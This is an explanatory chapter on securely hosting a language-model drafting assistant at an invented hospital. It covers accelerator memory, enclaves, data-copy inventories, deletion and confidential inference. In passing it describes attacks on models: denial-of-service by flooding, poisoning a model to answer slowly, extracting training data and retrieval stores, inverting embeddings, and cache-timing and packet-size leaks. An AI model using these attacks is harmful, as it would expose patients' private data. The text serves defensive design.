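Three cards would have enough memory for the first row. But *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) explains that software commonly divides the cache between cards by head. Eight heads do not divide evenly among three cards. The largest current accelerators avoid this problem. One GPU in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system has 288 GB, enough for any row of the table. The older H100 has 80 GB, which is too little for even the 16-bit weights of the larger model.

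Storing the weights in 4 bits each saves 105 GB, minus a little for the scaling factors that such formats need. The cache stays the same size and then makes up 70% of the total. Rounding the weights can also make the model's answers worse, so if the hospital will use the 4-bit version, it has to run its trial on that version.

Some software saves memory by discarding tokens from the cache when they seem unlikely to matter later. Singh warns that discarded tokens can't be recovered and that performance can collapse on tasks whose answers may depend on any earlier part of the text. A medical record contains many facts that appear once and matter later, such as a drug allergy, so the hospital should leave this feature off, even though the system will then handle fewer requests at once.

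Memory speed limits how fast the model generates text. For every new token, the accelerator has to read all the weights and the request's cache. A Rubin GPU reads 19.2 TB per second, so reading 140 GB of weights takes 7.3 milliseconds. The 140 billion operations for the token take only 0.035 milliseconds at the chip's stated peak. Serving software uses the otherwise idle arithmetic units by batching, which means reading the weights once and advancing several requests by one token each. With eight requests, each step produces eight tokens in 11.7 milliseconds, compared with one token in 7.8 milliseconds for a request running alone.

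The gain from batching shrinks as requests get longer, because each request has its own cache and the accelerator must read every cache. When requests are 32,000 tokens long, reading the caches of fourteen requests takes longer than reading the weights.

When the model reads the prompt, by contrast, the accelerator processes the tokens in parallel, and its arithmetic speed is the limit. A prompt of 32,000 tokens takes about 4.5 quadrillion operations by the formula, and comparing the tokens with one another adds roughly 30%.

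The hospital's cards are slower than a Rubin GPU, at about 1.6 TB per second each. Two of them, running eight requests with 4-bit weights, need at least 37 milliseconds per step, so a draft of 400 tokens takes about 15 seconds. If the two cards together sustain 500 trillion operations per second, reading the prompt takes another 12 seconds. The hospital expects 400 drafts a day, which would take three hours if run one after another at 27 seconds each. It has to buy the cards for their memory, and they will be idle most of the day.

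### How the hardware strains the existing zones

If the accelerators sit idle, other groups may want to use them. The radiology department may want to run an image model, for example, or a research group may want to train one. Programs under different security policies would then share one card, which can leak data from one user to another.

Batching mixes data even if the model is used only for drafting. Requests join and leave the batch at every token, and all of them draw on one pool of cache memory. Requests that begin with identical text can share stored blocks, which saves memory on the hospital's standing instructions. The records database keeps Mr Adams's data separate from Mrs Brown's by checking each lookup, but inside the accelerator only the serving software keeps them separate. Li and colleagues note that designs that store caches elsewhere or reuse them often do not specify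 how they isolate one user's data from another's.

When an accelerator runs short of memory, some serving software moves part of the cache to the server's main memory, to another machine or to a solid-state drive. A cache built from a medical record can then end up on a drive that nobody approved for medical records. The hospital should disable this feature or approve the drive first.

An accelerator also needs a driver, which usually runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. A flaw in the driver can therefore let an attacker bypass every other permission on the machine. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2023) counts GPUs and computing clusters among the additions that give attackers new ways to attack a system. If the hospital installed an accelerator card in its database server, the card's driver would become part of the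 trusted computing base for every medical record.

The card uses direct memory access, which lets it read and write the server's main memory without the main processor handling each transfer. File permissions do not apply to these transfers. Most servers have a unit that can confine a device to certain regions of memory, but someone has to switch it on, and the driver and operating system have to set it up correctly. Clusters extend direct memory access across a network, so one machine can read a second machine's memory without involving the second machine's processor. Software on the second machine then cannot check what leaves it, so a trust boundary between the two needs a check in the network or its hardware.

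All this makes an outside service attractive. Singh calculates that an H100 needs to batch about 295 requests to make full use of its arithmetic on 16-bit weights. A provider with many customers can approach that number when requests are short, but a hospital with 400 messages a day cannot. Providers also get the newest hardware first, and NVIDIA expects Vera Rubin to produce tokens at a tenth of the previous generation's cost. Part of the saving comes from running many customers' requests on the same accelerators, which means the hospital's patient data would share memory with other customers' data.

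### Overload and outages

The accelerator has eight places, so one patient's message can delay another's. Brauchler warns that attackers may flood a model with requests to deny it to other users, or may use its computing power for their own tasks. Far fewer requests could stall the hospital's component. If a message led the model to write 20,000 tokens instead of 400, it would hold its place for more than twelve minutes, and eight such messages at once would stop all drafting for that long.

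Long answers also require disproportionately more reading from the cache. The model rereads the whole cache at every step, so an answer of *T* tokens to a prompt of *S* tokens requires reading *TS* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2 cached tokens. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, an answer fifty times as long needs about sixty-five times as much reading.

The cause may also be in the weights. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that poisons a model's training examples so that the model uses more energy and answers more slowly but is no less accurate. The effect depends on the hardware and was demonstrated on mobile processors. Still, a hospital that scored only the quality of drafts in its trial would miss such an attack, so the trial should also record how long each draft takes.

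The hospital's engineers can prevent most overload by setting limits before work reaches the accelerator. The portal limits the length of each message and the number a patient can send per hour. The retrieval software limits how much of the record it adds. The serving software caps each draft at 800 tokens and handles at most eight requests at once, while the rest wait. The component's database account also has a limit, because too many lookups could slow down the queries that doctors make on the wards. For the same reason, the model should not share a server with the clinical application.

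The hospital has to decide in advance what happens when the model is unavailable, as it still sometimes will be. The safest arrangement puts each message in the nurses' queue as soon as it arrives and attaches a draft later if one is ready. A patient who reports chest pain then never waits for the model, and if the server fails, the nurses see messages without drafts, as they did before the model was added. Few learned components have such an easy fallback. If a component that steers a machine fails, the system may have only milliseconds to replace it.

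Two other fallbacks are convenient but can be dangerous. If the software switches to an outside service when the local model stops responding, the hospital will be sending records out of the building during an outage, when its engineers are busy with other problems. Switching to a smaller spare model is reasonable only if the hospital has tested that model as carefully as the main one.

The fallback also needs people. Suppose a nurse takes five minutes to write a reply and two to check a draft. Then 400 replies a day take about 33 hours of work without the model and about 13 with it. If the hospital cuts its staff to match the lower figure, each day of an outage leaves 20 hours of work undone. The hospital could keep a list of staff to call in, and schedule an occasional day without drafts so that nurses stay in practice at writing replies.

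### Four places to run it

The hospital can run the model on people's own devices, in the records enclave, in a new enclave or at an outside service.

| Host | For | Against | What the hospital has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' or clinicians' devices | No model server to send data to; works without a network | Little memory; a copy of the model on every device | Each device, its operating system and whoever is holding it |
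| The existing records enclave | Records stay inside their perimeter | New drivers, libraries and strangers' text enter the most protected zone | The whole component, right beside the database |
| A new enclave for the model | One purpose, so its rules can be narrow | Hardware to buy and another zone to maintain | The card, its driver, the serving software and their administrators |
| An outside service | No hardware to buy, spare capacity and a choice of larger models | Parts of records leave the hospital; an internet fault stops the drafts | The provider, its staff, its systems and its suppliers |

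**Devices.** Huang and colleagues say on-device models offer better privacy, shorter delays and offline use, and cite versions of Google's Gemma 4 made for phones. The privacy benefit depends on the data starting on the device and belonging to its user. At this hospital, patients are not allowed to see their own records, so giving the prescriptions to a model on a patient's phone would break that rule.

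Running the model on a clinician's device is more promising. The clinical application already displays records there, and the model could start drafting when the clinician opens the message. Every lookup would then be in a logged-in clinician's name, even for messages that arrive overnight. But no draft would be ready when the clinician opened the message, and a phone or tablet cannot hold even the 35 GB version of the larger model. NVIDIA sells a 96 GB workstation card that could, but the hospital would need one for every desk.

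Anyone who has the device also has the model, so an attacker can install an app on their own phone and study its model unnoticed. One attack in the survey succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps whose models were adapted from public ones. Developers can encrypt the model or tie it to its app, but the device has to decrypt the model to run it, and the checks run on hardware the attacker controls. Protected memory helps, but in one system for phones it delayed a language model's first token by 5% to 28%. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, and Huang and colleagues list prompt injection on devices as future work, so these figures are weak evidence of how a drafting model would fare.

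If anyone can download the model's weights, theft matters less to the hospital than tampering. Theft matters more if the hospital trains the model on its own records, because every device would then carry a file as sensitive as those records.

If the model ran in the records enclave, beside the database, a record would travel only a few metres. But the hospital would be bringing a large body of frequently updated software into the enclave and feeding it text written by strangers. Anyone who took over the model server would already be next to the database, inside the gateway meant to keep outsiders away from it.

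**An outside service** is the only option that leaves the hardware estimate to someone else. A provider with specialist security staff may also run its servers better than a small clinic could. But every prompt contains part of a record, and the clinic has to trust people it cannot supervise with it. A hardware enclave at the provider can reduce how much the clinic has to rely on the provider's promises.

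### An enclave built around the weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most demanding plan for a purpose-built zone. It is a first draft for companies that develop the most capable models. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand operations on the scale of a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. The standard puts every system that touches the weights in a Weight Enclave, inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world.

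Each Weight Enclave occupies a single building. It runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run programs there interactively. When a model generates code for an experiment, that code runs elsewhere in the larger network, in a confined machine with few privileges. The accelerators must be able to block the server they are plugged into from accessing sensitive regions of their memory, including by direct memory access.

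The standard's most distinctive rule is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works even if an attacker has defeated every other defence, because the weights are far larger than the model's answers. For example, 400 drafts a day come to less than a megabyte of text. A connection limited to one kilobyte per second could carry them a hundred times over, but would take more than four years to transfer 140 GB of weights.

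The same limit would do little to protect the hospital's patient records. At one kilobyte per second, 32,000 tokens of a patient's record would leave in under three minutes. Thiergart and colleagues state that the rule assumes the protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. A hospital running a public model is protecting the records in the prompts, which are tiny compared with the weights, and even a 32,000-token prompt holds less text than a day's drafts.

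The draft standard acknowledges that current accelerators do not meet its requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the main processor for part of their memory isolation, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The standard also requires staff to screen all outside data for content designed to manipulate models, though it notes that the best available screening fails against sophisticated attackers. The hospital receives messages from the public all day, so it cannot assume that a filter will remove the dangerous ones.

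Even so, the hospital can separate the weights from everything that does not need them, as the standard does. A server that runs a model only has to receive and return text, so it does not need a database account, an email account or a route to the internet.

### The hospital's choice

The hospital builds a new enclave for the model in its own machine room, with one server and two 96 GB cards. The drafting software stays in the clinical zone. It holds the component's database account, looks up the record, sends the prompt to the model server and carries out any tool call that comes back. The firewall lets the model server answer those requests and blocks everything else it tries to send. Administrators bring in weights and drivers only after checking where they came from and testing them.

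An attacker who took over the model server could read every prompt sent to it, covering perhaps 400 patients a day, and could falsify drafts. But they could not log in to the database, and any lookup they requested through a tool call would return only the record of the patient who had written in. If the hospital had put the model in the records enclave, the attacker would be on the database's own network.

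Two cards can hold either model the hospital is considering. The larger model needs both cards and 4-bit weights. Qwen3.6-27B fits on one card, so each card could run its own copy and drafting could continue if one failed. The hospital should choose between the models based on the quality of their drafts in the trial. It does not buy a second server, because the nurses can work without drafts until somebody repairs the first.

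On the data-flow diagram, the engineers erase the dotted arrow showing prompts going to the supplier. They draw a boundary around the model server, add arrows for incoming prompts, outgoing text and updates, and mark the outgoing text as untrusted. They add no arrow for the other departments that wanted to use the idle cards, so those departments will have to request access.

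## Tracking every copy of data the component makes

The firewall around the new enclave controls where a patient's data can go, but not how many copies the component makes of it. Suppose a patient, Mrs Brown, writes that her new tablets make her dizzy. The drafting software puts her message and part of her record into a prompt, the accelerator turns the prompt into an attention cache, a log keeps the text, and the clinician's corrections go into a file for measuring errors. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends documenting such assets from creation to decommissioning. For each copy, the hospital's engineers write down who can read it, how long it lasts and how to delete it.

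### Training sets and the weights made from them

The supplier's training data never enters the hospital. For trials, the hospital uses 300 of its own past messages, whose senders agreed to this use. It keeps them for a year. Two engineers can read them and can delete any message by its patient number.

The hospital may later want a second set for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. This could make the drafts sound more like the hospital's nurses. Fine-tuning would take thousands of real messages and replies, stored in a folder that the people doing the training can open. Some of the text would remain in the model's weights even after the folder was deleted.

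Researchers test for memorisation by extraction, which means finding an input that makes a model output part of its training data word for word. In a survey of 120 studies, Zhou and colleagues report that memorisation grows log-linearly with model size and with the number of duplicates, so each tenfold increase in duplicates adds about the same amount of memorised text. Training a model to follow its developer's policies doesn't prevent extraction. For example, one attack made ChatGPT emit training data at about 150 times the normal rate. Researchers have also extracted personal information from fine-tuned models.

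A membership inference attack tries only to tell whether a given text was in the training data. In a large evaluation, such attacks barely beat random guessing on pretraining data, the huge collection used to train a model from scratch. Many earlier attacks had succeeded because of other differences between the texts inside and outside the training set. But Zhou and colleagues consider fine-tuning data at greater risk because the set is small and heavily duplicated. Medical notes are especially repetitive because clinicians often copy old notes into new ones. Even if the average success rate is low, a single extracted diagnosis is a breach for a hospital.

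Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules give an answer that doesn't depend on how good the attacks are. The training program reads every document *d* in the set and writes the weights, so

*S*(*d*) ≤ *S*(training program) ≤ *S*(weights) for every *d*.

The weights therefore need the highest rank of any document in the set and the labels of all the patients in it. Software reads the weights to produce a draft, so *S*(weights) ≤ *S*(draft) as well. If the hospital fine-tuned on 5,000 patients' messages, every draft would carry 5,000 labels. No clinician treats that many people, so each draft would need an exception before anyone could open it. Under Biba's integrity rules, the weights are also no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy message in the set.

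Differential privacy could justify a lower level. It adds noise during training so that no one person's data changes the weights much, which usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. However, Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that software around the model, such as a filter that removes duplicate training data, can leak information and invalidate a guarantee proved for the model alone.

Another approach is to train a separate model for each access level, or a separate adapter, which is a small set of weights added to a shared base model. A common kind of adapter learns two thin tables, *d* × *r* and *r* × *d*, and adds their product to a *d* × *d* table of the base model's weights without changing that table. With *d* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, the original table has 67,108,864 numbers and the adapter has 262,144, or one for every 256. A server can hold many adapters and apply each one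 only for people who may see the data it was trained on. To remove some of that data, an engineer deletes the adapter and trains a new one without the unwanted documents, leaving the base model unchanged.

This works only if the base model contains nothing protected and the serving software always picks the right adapter, which makes that software part of the trusted computing base. The method suits a company with a few broad levels, such as public, staff and board. But people may belong to several compartments at once, and ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations. The hospital has a compartment for every patient. An adapter for the cardiology ward would mix data from all the ward's patients, and one patient has too few messages to train a separate adapter.

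The hospital decides to put Mrs Brown's data in the prompt rather than fine-tune the model on it. In the prompt, the data lasts for minutes and doesn't affect anyone else's reply.

### Prompts, and whether the model is a third party

A prompt stays in the memory of the drafting server and the model server until the draft is finished, and the administrators of either server could read it. Serving software often marks used memory as free without erasing it, so the hospital resets the accelerators and restarts the software every night. It also switches off crash dumps, the files in which an operating system saves a failed program's memory.

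This problem is harder for messaging companies that use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the intended recipients read a message. The company passes along the encrypted text but has no key to decrypt it. If an assistant in the app summarises a conversation on the company's servers, the app has to send the readable text to a machine that the encryption was meant to exclude.

Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) point out in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that end-to-end encryption is meant to prevent anyone outside a conversation from learning anything about a message's content, even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. A summary, an embedding or a yes-or-no classification of a message therefore breaks that guarantee if it reaches the company running the service.

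They therefore conclude that training a shared model on encrypted messages breaks the promise of end-to-end encryption, but that processing messages for an assistant may be compatible with it. Developers should prefer processing on the user's own device. If processing happens elsewhere, no third party may see or use the content, and the system may use it only to fulfil that user's requests. A company whose default settings let a third party use the content should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification. Assistants should generally be off until users turn them on.

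An assistant that is on by default can process everyone's conversations, and in a group, one member's assistant also reads what the others wrote. One objection is that any recipient can already forward a message or read it aloud, so asking an assistant about it is just another choice the recipient may make. But someone who forwards a message makes one decision about one message. Knodel and colleagues say a company has to consider group consent, how narrow the consent is, and how easily users can withdraw it.

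When the paper came out, Apple and Samsung had recently launched features that process such messages on the device. WhatsApp has since built protected servers for requests that need a larger model. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether hardware can make a company's server as private as the user's phone.

The hospital makes no such promise for its portal, because it is the intended recipient of Mrs Brown's message. Its engineers still use two parts of the analysis. They count anything computed from a patient's text as a copy, including lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, and they let the component use a patient's data only to answer that patient.

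### Retrieved passages and the search index

The retrieval software has to find the few relevant passages in a record that may run to hundreds of pages. It uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The software divides each note into passages, computes an embedding for each one and stores the embeddings in an index. When a message arrives, it computes the message's embedding and looks for the closest ones in the index.

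Zhou and colleagues report that attackers can turn embeddings, including those from commercial services, back into text close to the original. An index of this kind therefore needs the same protection as the notes, though a team might store it with less care because it looks like meaningless numbers. The hospital keeps its index in the records enclave.

If one index covers every patient and the software returns the closest passages without checking access, Mrs Brown's message about dizziness will retrieve other patients' notes about dizziness. Telling the model to ignore those notes is not enough, because researchers have induced models to output the contents of retrieval stores. The software has to check access before it adds passages to the prompt.

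The hospital's software applies the filter before the search, so it searches only Mrs Brown's passages. Suppose instead that it fetched the 20 passages closest to her message about dizziness, a common complaint, and then discarded those she may not see. If the index holds two million passages from 50,000 patients, 40 each, and hers are no closer than anyone else's, the 20 will contain on average 0.0004 of hers, and the filter will almost always leave nothing. A developer who sees empty results may be tempted to loosen the filter. The software takes Mrs Brown's patient number from the portal login, because she could influence a number that the model supplied.

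The check should use current permissions. To save time, some systems copy each document's permissions into the index, where they go out of date. If the hospital later lets clinicians search records through the component, copied permissions could let a doctor who changed wards yesterday find the old ward's patients until the next index rebuild. The records database already looks up who is treating whom at each request, so the retrieval software queries it every time.

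Even a perfect check enforces only the permissions someone has set. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot, its assistant for office software, customers' file permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and much of their security relied on obscurity. A salary spreadsheet that every employee could open did little harm while nobody knew where it was, but an assistant that searches every file an employee may open can find it in seconds. The hospital therefore has to correct the permissions on any shared folders before indexing them.

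### Copilot and the confidential emails

Permission to read a document does not always include permission to put it in a prompt. Microsoft lets organisations attach sensitivity labels to emails and files, and write data-loss-prevention policies that stop Copilot from processing items with those labels. This control failed in early 2026. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using emails marked confidential. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft said a code error had let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

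Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reported that the fix was still incomplete in mid-February, that Britain's National Health Service had flagged the fault internally, and that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations it affected. Microsoft later told Windows Report that it had deployed an update to enterprise customers worldwide, and that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*).

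The emails were the users' own, which is an important limit on the harm. But Microsoft also described its data protection policies as intact, which is hard to accept because customers had written a policy to keep certain text out of Copilot, and the text went in. Once a summary exists, a user can paste it into a document without noticing that it came from a confidential email.

Sent Items is an obvious place for confidential mail, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros notes, so a test there should have been easy. To catch similar errors, the hospital's engineers put a marked test record in every store the retrieval software can reach and check, after each software update as well, that it never appears in a prompt. They also wait before trusting a new rule. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) found that policies took a long time to work, including one to stop Copilot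 from using external email.

A working policy can still reveal that protected content exists. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the policy after the fix with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content. This is harmless when the user wrote the email. In a hospital, "there is a psychiatric note that I cannot show you" would disclose something private, so the retrieval software has to return the same empty result whether or not a forbidden note exists.

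### Recall, an index of everything on the screen

Microsoft's Recall shows what can happen when software builds an index before its designers have decided how to protect that index. This Windows feature takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and lets users search for anything they have seen on their PC. It makes another copy of data that appears on the screen, even if the program displaying that data protects it well. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports that the original design left passwords, financial information and private keys in unsecured text files. Microsoft put Recall on hold in June 2024, after the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that attackers could extract information from its unencrypted database.

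Microsoft described the redesign that September in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). Recall takes no screenshots unless the user turns it on. Windows encrypts the screenshots, and also the search index, because the numbers in the index may reveal private information. The keys work only inside an enclave that Windows isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrators, and users must prove their identity before searching. Users can limit how long Recall keeps its content and how much disk space it fills, and can delete everything from a period of time, an app or a website. A filter, on by default, tries to keep out passwords and card numbers.

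Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025. In March 2026 Hagenah reported another way to extract its content, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. The weak point was the program that displays the results, which runs outside the enclave. Hagenah found no fault with the enclave or the encryption. After the user signed in, other software under the same account could collect the decrypted screenshots and text from that program. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying that this access fell within Recall's documented design.

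Microsoft says the display program runs outside the enclave and is untrusted. It also says that time limits and protection against repeated queries restrict what malicious software can take while the user is signed in. According to iTnews, Hagenah's demonstration could extract the full database content, which suggests that those limits were too weak. The redesign still helps against someone who copies the files from a stolen laptop, but not much against malicious software that waits for the user to sign in.

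As of October 2026, Recall was still built into Windows 11. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reports that Microsoft is also testing Context Vault, a separate app that users have to install themselves and that holds only what they add by hand. Context Vault makes far fewer copies than Recall, but users can't search it for things they didn't think to save.

The hospital has the same weak point on its clinicians' computers. The index is safe in the records enclave, but malware on a clinician's computer could read each draft as the clinician opens it. The clinical application therefore logs out idle users and limits how many drafts one account can open in an hour.

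### Caches shared between users

When prompts that begin with the same text share part of the attention cache, the response to the later one starts sooner. Zhou and colleagues describe attacks that use this time difference to check guesses about another user's prompt, one token at a time. In the second half of 2024, an audit of 17 commercial providers detected prompt caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users.

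A separate cache for each user closes this leak but gives up most of the saving. A system called SafeKV tries to prevent the leak and keep the saving by detecting which parts of a prompt are sensitive and sharing only the rest. It stopped over 94% of timing attacks on average and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as separate caches did. But its protection depends on a program recognizing sensitive details in free text, and the program could miss an unusual diagnosis or a nickname.

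The hospital doesn't need that judgement, because the serving software shares only the standing instructions that start every prompt, and these contain no patient data. Patients would also find it hard to measure the delay, because they receive replies only when a clinician sends them. If another department gains access to the cards and sends prompts directly, its users could measure it, so a rule against ever sharing patient text is worth having in advance.

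A semantic cache is riskier because it returns a stored answer whenever a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. Mrs Brown's question about dizziness could return the answer written for Mr Adams, including his dose, and the retrieval check would never run, so the hospital leaves this feature off.

### Logs, corrections and drafts

The NCSC recommends logging users' requests to a model, since an attack may show up only as a pattern across many of them. But a log with the full text of every prompt becomes a second collection of medical records. At 400 messages a day, a log that keeps prompts for 14 days holds 5,600 of them, and one that keeps them for a year holds 146,000. Removing names helps less than it seems to, because language models can infer facts such as a person's location and income from ordinary text, according to Zhou and colleagues.

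The hospital keeps two logs. The first records events without their text, listing the time, the patient number, the notes the software retrieved, any tool calls and the model version. It is kept for a year, and the engineers use it to look for unusual patterns. The second contains the full prompts and drafts, which they need to investigate a particular failure. It is kept for 14 days, and only two members of the security staff can read it.

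When a clinician edits a draft, the software saves the original and the edited version so the quality team can count the errors that reviewers catch. These corrections repeat much of the patient's message and record. They are also excellent training data, so somebody will eventually propose training a model on them. Knodel and colleagues report that companies have been quietly changing their terms of service to train models on more of the data they hold. The hospital records the purpose of the corrections in its inventory and deletes the corrections after 90 days, so a later team would need fresh approval to collect a training set.

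Drafts, like the weights, need the protection level of whatever went into them. Microsoft has begun to automate this. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that since a release on 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates take the highest sensitivity label among their sources. A test report based on a highly confidential conversation got that label without anyone setting it. According to Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026), an audio summary also takes the strictest label when a user saves it to OneDrive, but one that stays in a notebook has no label for now.

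Two patients' records can be equally confidential, so the highest label alone would not keep them apart, and the hospital needs a label for each patient here too. Each draft carries the number of the one patient it concerns, and the clinical application shows it only to clinicians treating that patient.

Encrypted traffic between servers can still reveal information about a draft. Many services send an answer one token at a time, so the size of each packet reveals the token's length. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used packet sizes to reconstruct 29% of commercial assistants' responses and infer the topic of 55%. The hospital's clinicians never watch a draft being written, so its model server sends each one whole.

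### The hospital's inventory

The retention periods below are the invented hospital's own choices, and a real one would have to fit them to local law.

| Copy | Who can read it | How long it lasts | How the hospital deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial messages | Two engineers | 12 months | By patient number |
| Fine-tuning set and adapted weights | Nobody, because the hospital makes none | – | – |
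| Prompt, including retrieved passages | Administrators of the drafting and model servers | Until the draft is finished; traces in memory until the nightly reset | Automatically |
| Search index | Retrieval software and enclave administrators | As long as the note it comes from | By patient number |
| Attention cache | Administrators of the model server | Same as the prompt | Automatically |
| Event log, without text | Engineers and security staff | 12 months | By expiry only |
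| Full-text log | Two security staff | 14 days | By destroying the patient's key |
| Clinicians' corrections | Quality team | 90 days | By patient number |
| Drafts | Clinicians treating the patient | 7 days after a reply goes out, or 30 days if none does | By patient number |
| Sent reply | The patient, and anyone who may read the record | As long as the medical record | Under the rules for medical records |
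| Backups of the trial messages, logs, corrections and drafts | Backup administrators | 35 days | By expiry only |

Nobody should be able to edit the full-text log, because an intruder could then hide an attack, but the hospital may have to remove one patient's text from it. The logging software therefore encrypts each patient's entries with that patient's own key, which is the key mentioned in the log's row. Destroying the key makes those entries unreadable everywhere, including in backups, and leaves the rest of the log untouched. The keys have their own backups, which last only seven days.

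### One deletion request

Mrs Brown sends her message on 3 March and receives a reply the same day. On 12 March she asks the hospital to delete what the component holds about her and to stop using it on her messages. The hospital will keep her medical record, which her doctors need.

The staff first confirm that the deletion request comes from her, because an attacker could delete data to destroy evidence. Hagenah found that software with no special permissions could delete Recall's data without authentication.

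Next, an engineer marks her record so that the retrieval software skips it and her future messages go to a nurse without a draft. The engineer has to do this before deleting anything, because the nightly indexing program would otherwise read her notes and rebuild whatever the engineer had removed that day.

The engineer then deletes the patient's 40 passages from the index, an older message from the trial set, and the clinician's corrections to her reply. A member of the security staff destroys her log key. The reset on the night of 3 March had already cleared the prompt and the attention cache, and her draft expired on 10 March.

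Deleting her data from the backups takes longer. The last backup of her log key expires on 19 March, after which nobody can read her log entries. Her corrections and trial message remain in backups until 16 April. If a server fails before then and the staff restore an old backup, her data will return too. The hospital therefore keeps a separate list of deletions, containing only patient numbers and dates, and repeats those deletions after every restoration.

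The hospital tells her that three traces remain. The event log will show until the following March that the component handled a message from her. Her medical record contains the reply, including any sentences the model wrote. Her husband, who is also a patient, once mentioned her dizzy spells in a message. That message is filed under his number, so a search for her number won't find it.

The engineer finishes by searching each live store for an unusual phrase from her message, which should appear only in her medical record. If the hospital had fine-tuned the model on her messages, it would also have had to retrain from the supplier's weights without those messages, repeat its trial, and find every copy of the old weights file.

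## Running the model inside a hardware enclave

The hospital keeps its prompts in its own machine room. A small clinic nearby wants the same drafts but would have to rent a model server. A hardware enclave could let the clinic use a rented server without trusting the server's administrators.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, describes how such a service could work. The design involves three parties who need not trust one another: the customer who owns the data, the provider who owns the machines, and a model owner who does not want the provider to copy the weights.

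### How the enclave serves one request

Before anything runs, the parties need to agree on the program that will handle the clinic's data. It should only load a model, decrypt a prompt, run the model and encrypt the answer. The clinic, or an expert it trusts, reads the source code and compiles it. If the build is reproducible, everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and therefore the same hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. A matching hash proves to whoever repeated the build that the provider's file comes from the source they read, but not that the provider is running that file.

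The provider then starts the enclave. During startup, the hardware computes hashes, called measurements, of the boot software, the operating system and the program. The program creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the enclave holds the private key that decrypts it. The processor puts the measurements and the public key in a signed report, called the attestation. It proves to anyone who trusts the processor's manufacturer that a genuine processor started the measured code and that the public key belongs to that code.

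The GPU needs its own attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each H100 during manufacture, and the GPU signs its attestation report with a key derived from that key. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the report lets a checker verify that the GPU is a real NVIDIA Hopper model running in confidential mode. The program in the processor's enclave must check this report before it sends the GPU any data, because the provider's software chooses which GPU to connect.

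Next, the clinic's software checks the signatures, compares the measurements with the hash it expects, and confirms that the enclave is not in debug mode, which would let the provider look inside. It encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key only after these checks pass. The model owner's key server makes the same checks before it releases the key that decrypts the weights, and it encrypts that key so that only the enclave can read it. The clinic now knows which program can read its prompt, and the model owner knows which program can read the weights, but the checks don't establish that the program is free of bugs.

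If the engineers retire an enclave program because of a flaw but leave its hash on the key server's approved list, an attacker can start the old version, obtain a valid attestation and receive the key. If the key server runs in the provider's cloud, an administrator there may be able to edit the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the model owner can run the key server on its own machine or inside the enclave, though both options are harder to build.

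Inside the enclave, the program decrypts the prompt and must pass it to the GPU over wires that the provider could tap. The driver and the GPU therefore agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. The processor encrypts the data and puts it in ordinary memory, and the GPU copies and decrypts it. The session keys also let the driver and the GPU check that the data came from the other and that nobody altered it on the way. The answer returns by the same route, and the enclave encrypts it for the clinic.

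A provider could also decrypt the prompt when it arrives and then forward it to the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include this arrangement as an option. It still protects the weights, but it lets the provider read the clinic's data. The clinic therefore has to ask where its prompts are decrypted, even if a supplier has confirmed that the model runs in a hardware enclave.

### Fitting a neural network into a small enclave

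Early hardware enclaves had too little memory to serve the clinic. In 2018, Intel's SGX enclaves had 128 MB of protected memory. A program that needed more had to keep moving data in and out, encrypting and checking it each time. VGG16, a network that classifies images, has 550 MB of weights. The 16-bit weights of Qwen3.6-27B, one of the hospital's candidates, are about 400 times as large as the protected memory.

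Some researchers split the network, running a few layers inside the enclave and the rest on ordinary hardware. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues note in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that this is less secure. Whoever controls the ordinary hardware can read the intermediate results, which still contain information about the input.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) splits a neural network's computation between an enclave and an untrusted GPU. Matrix multiplications take up nearly all of the network's running time, so the enclave sends them to the GPU and checks the results. The enclave does the remaining steps itself. In VGG16, these make up about 1.5% of the computation.

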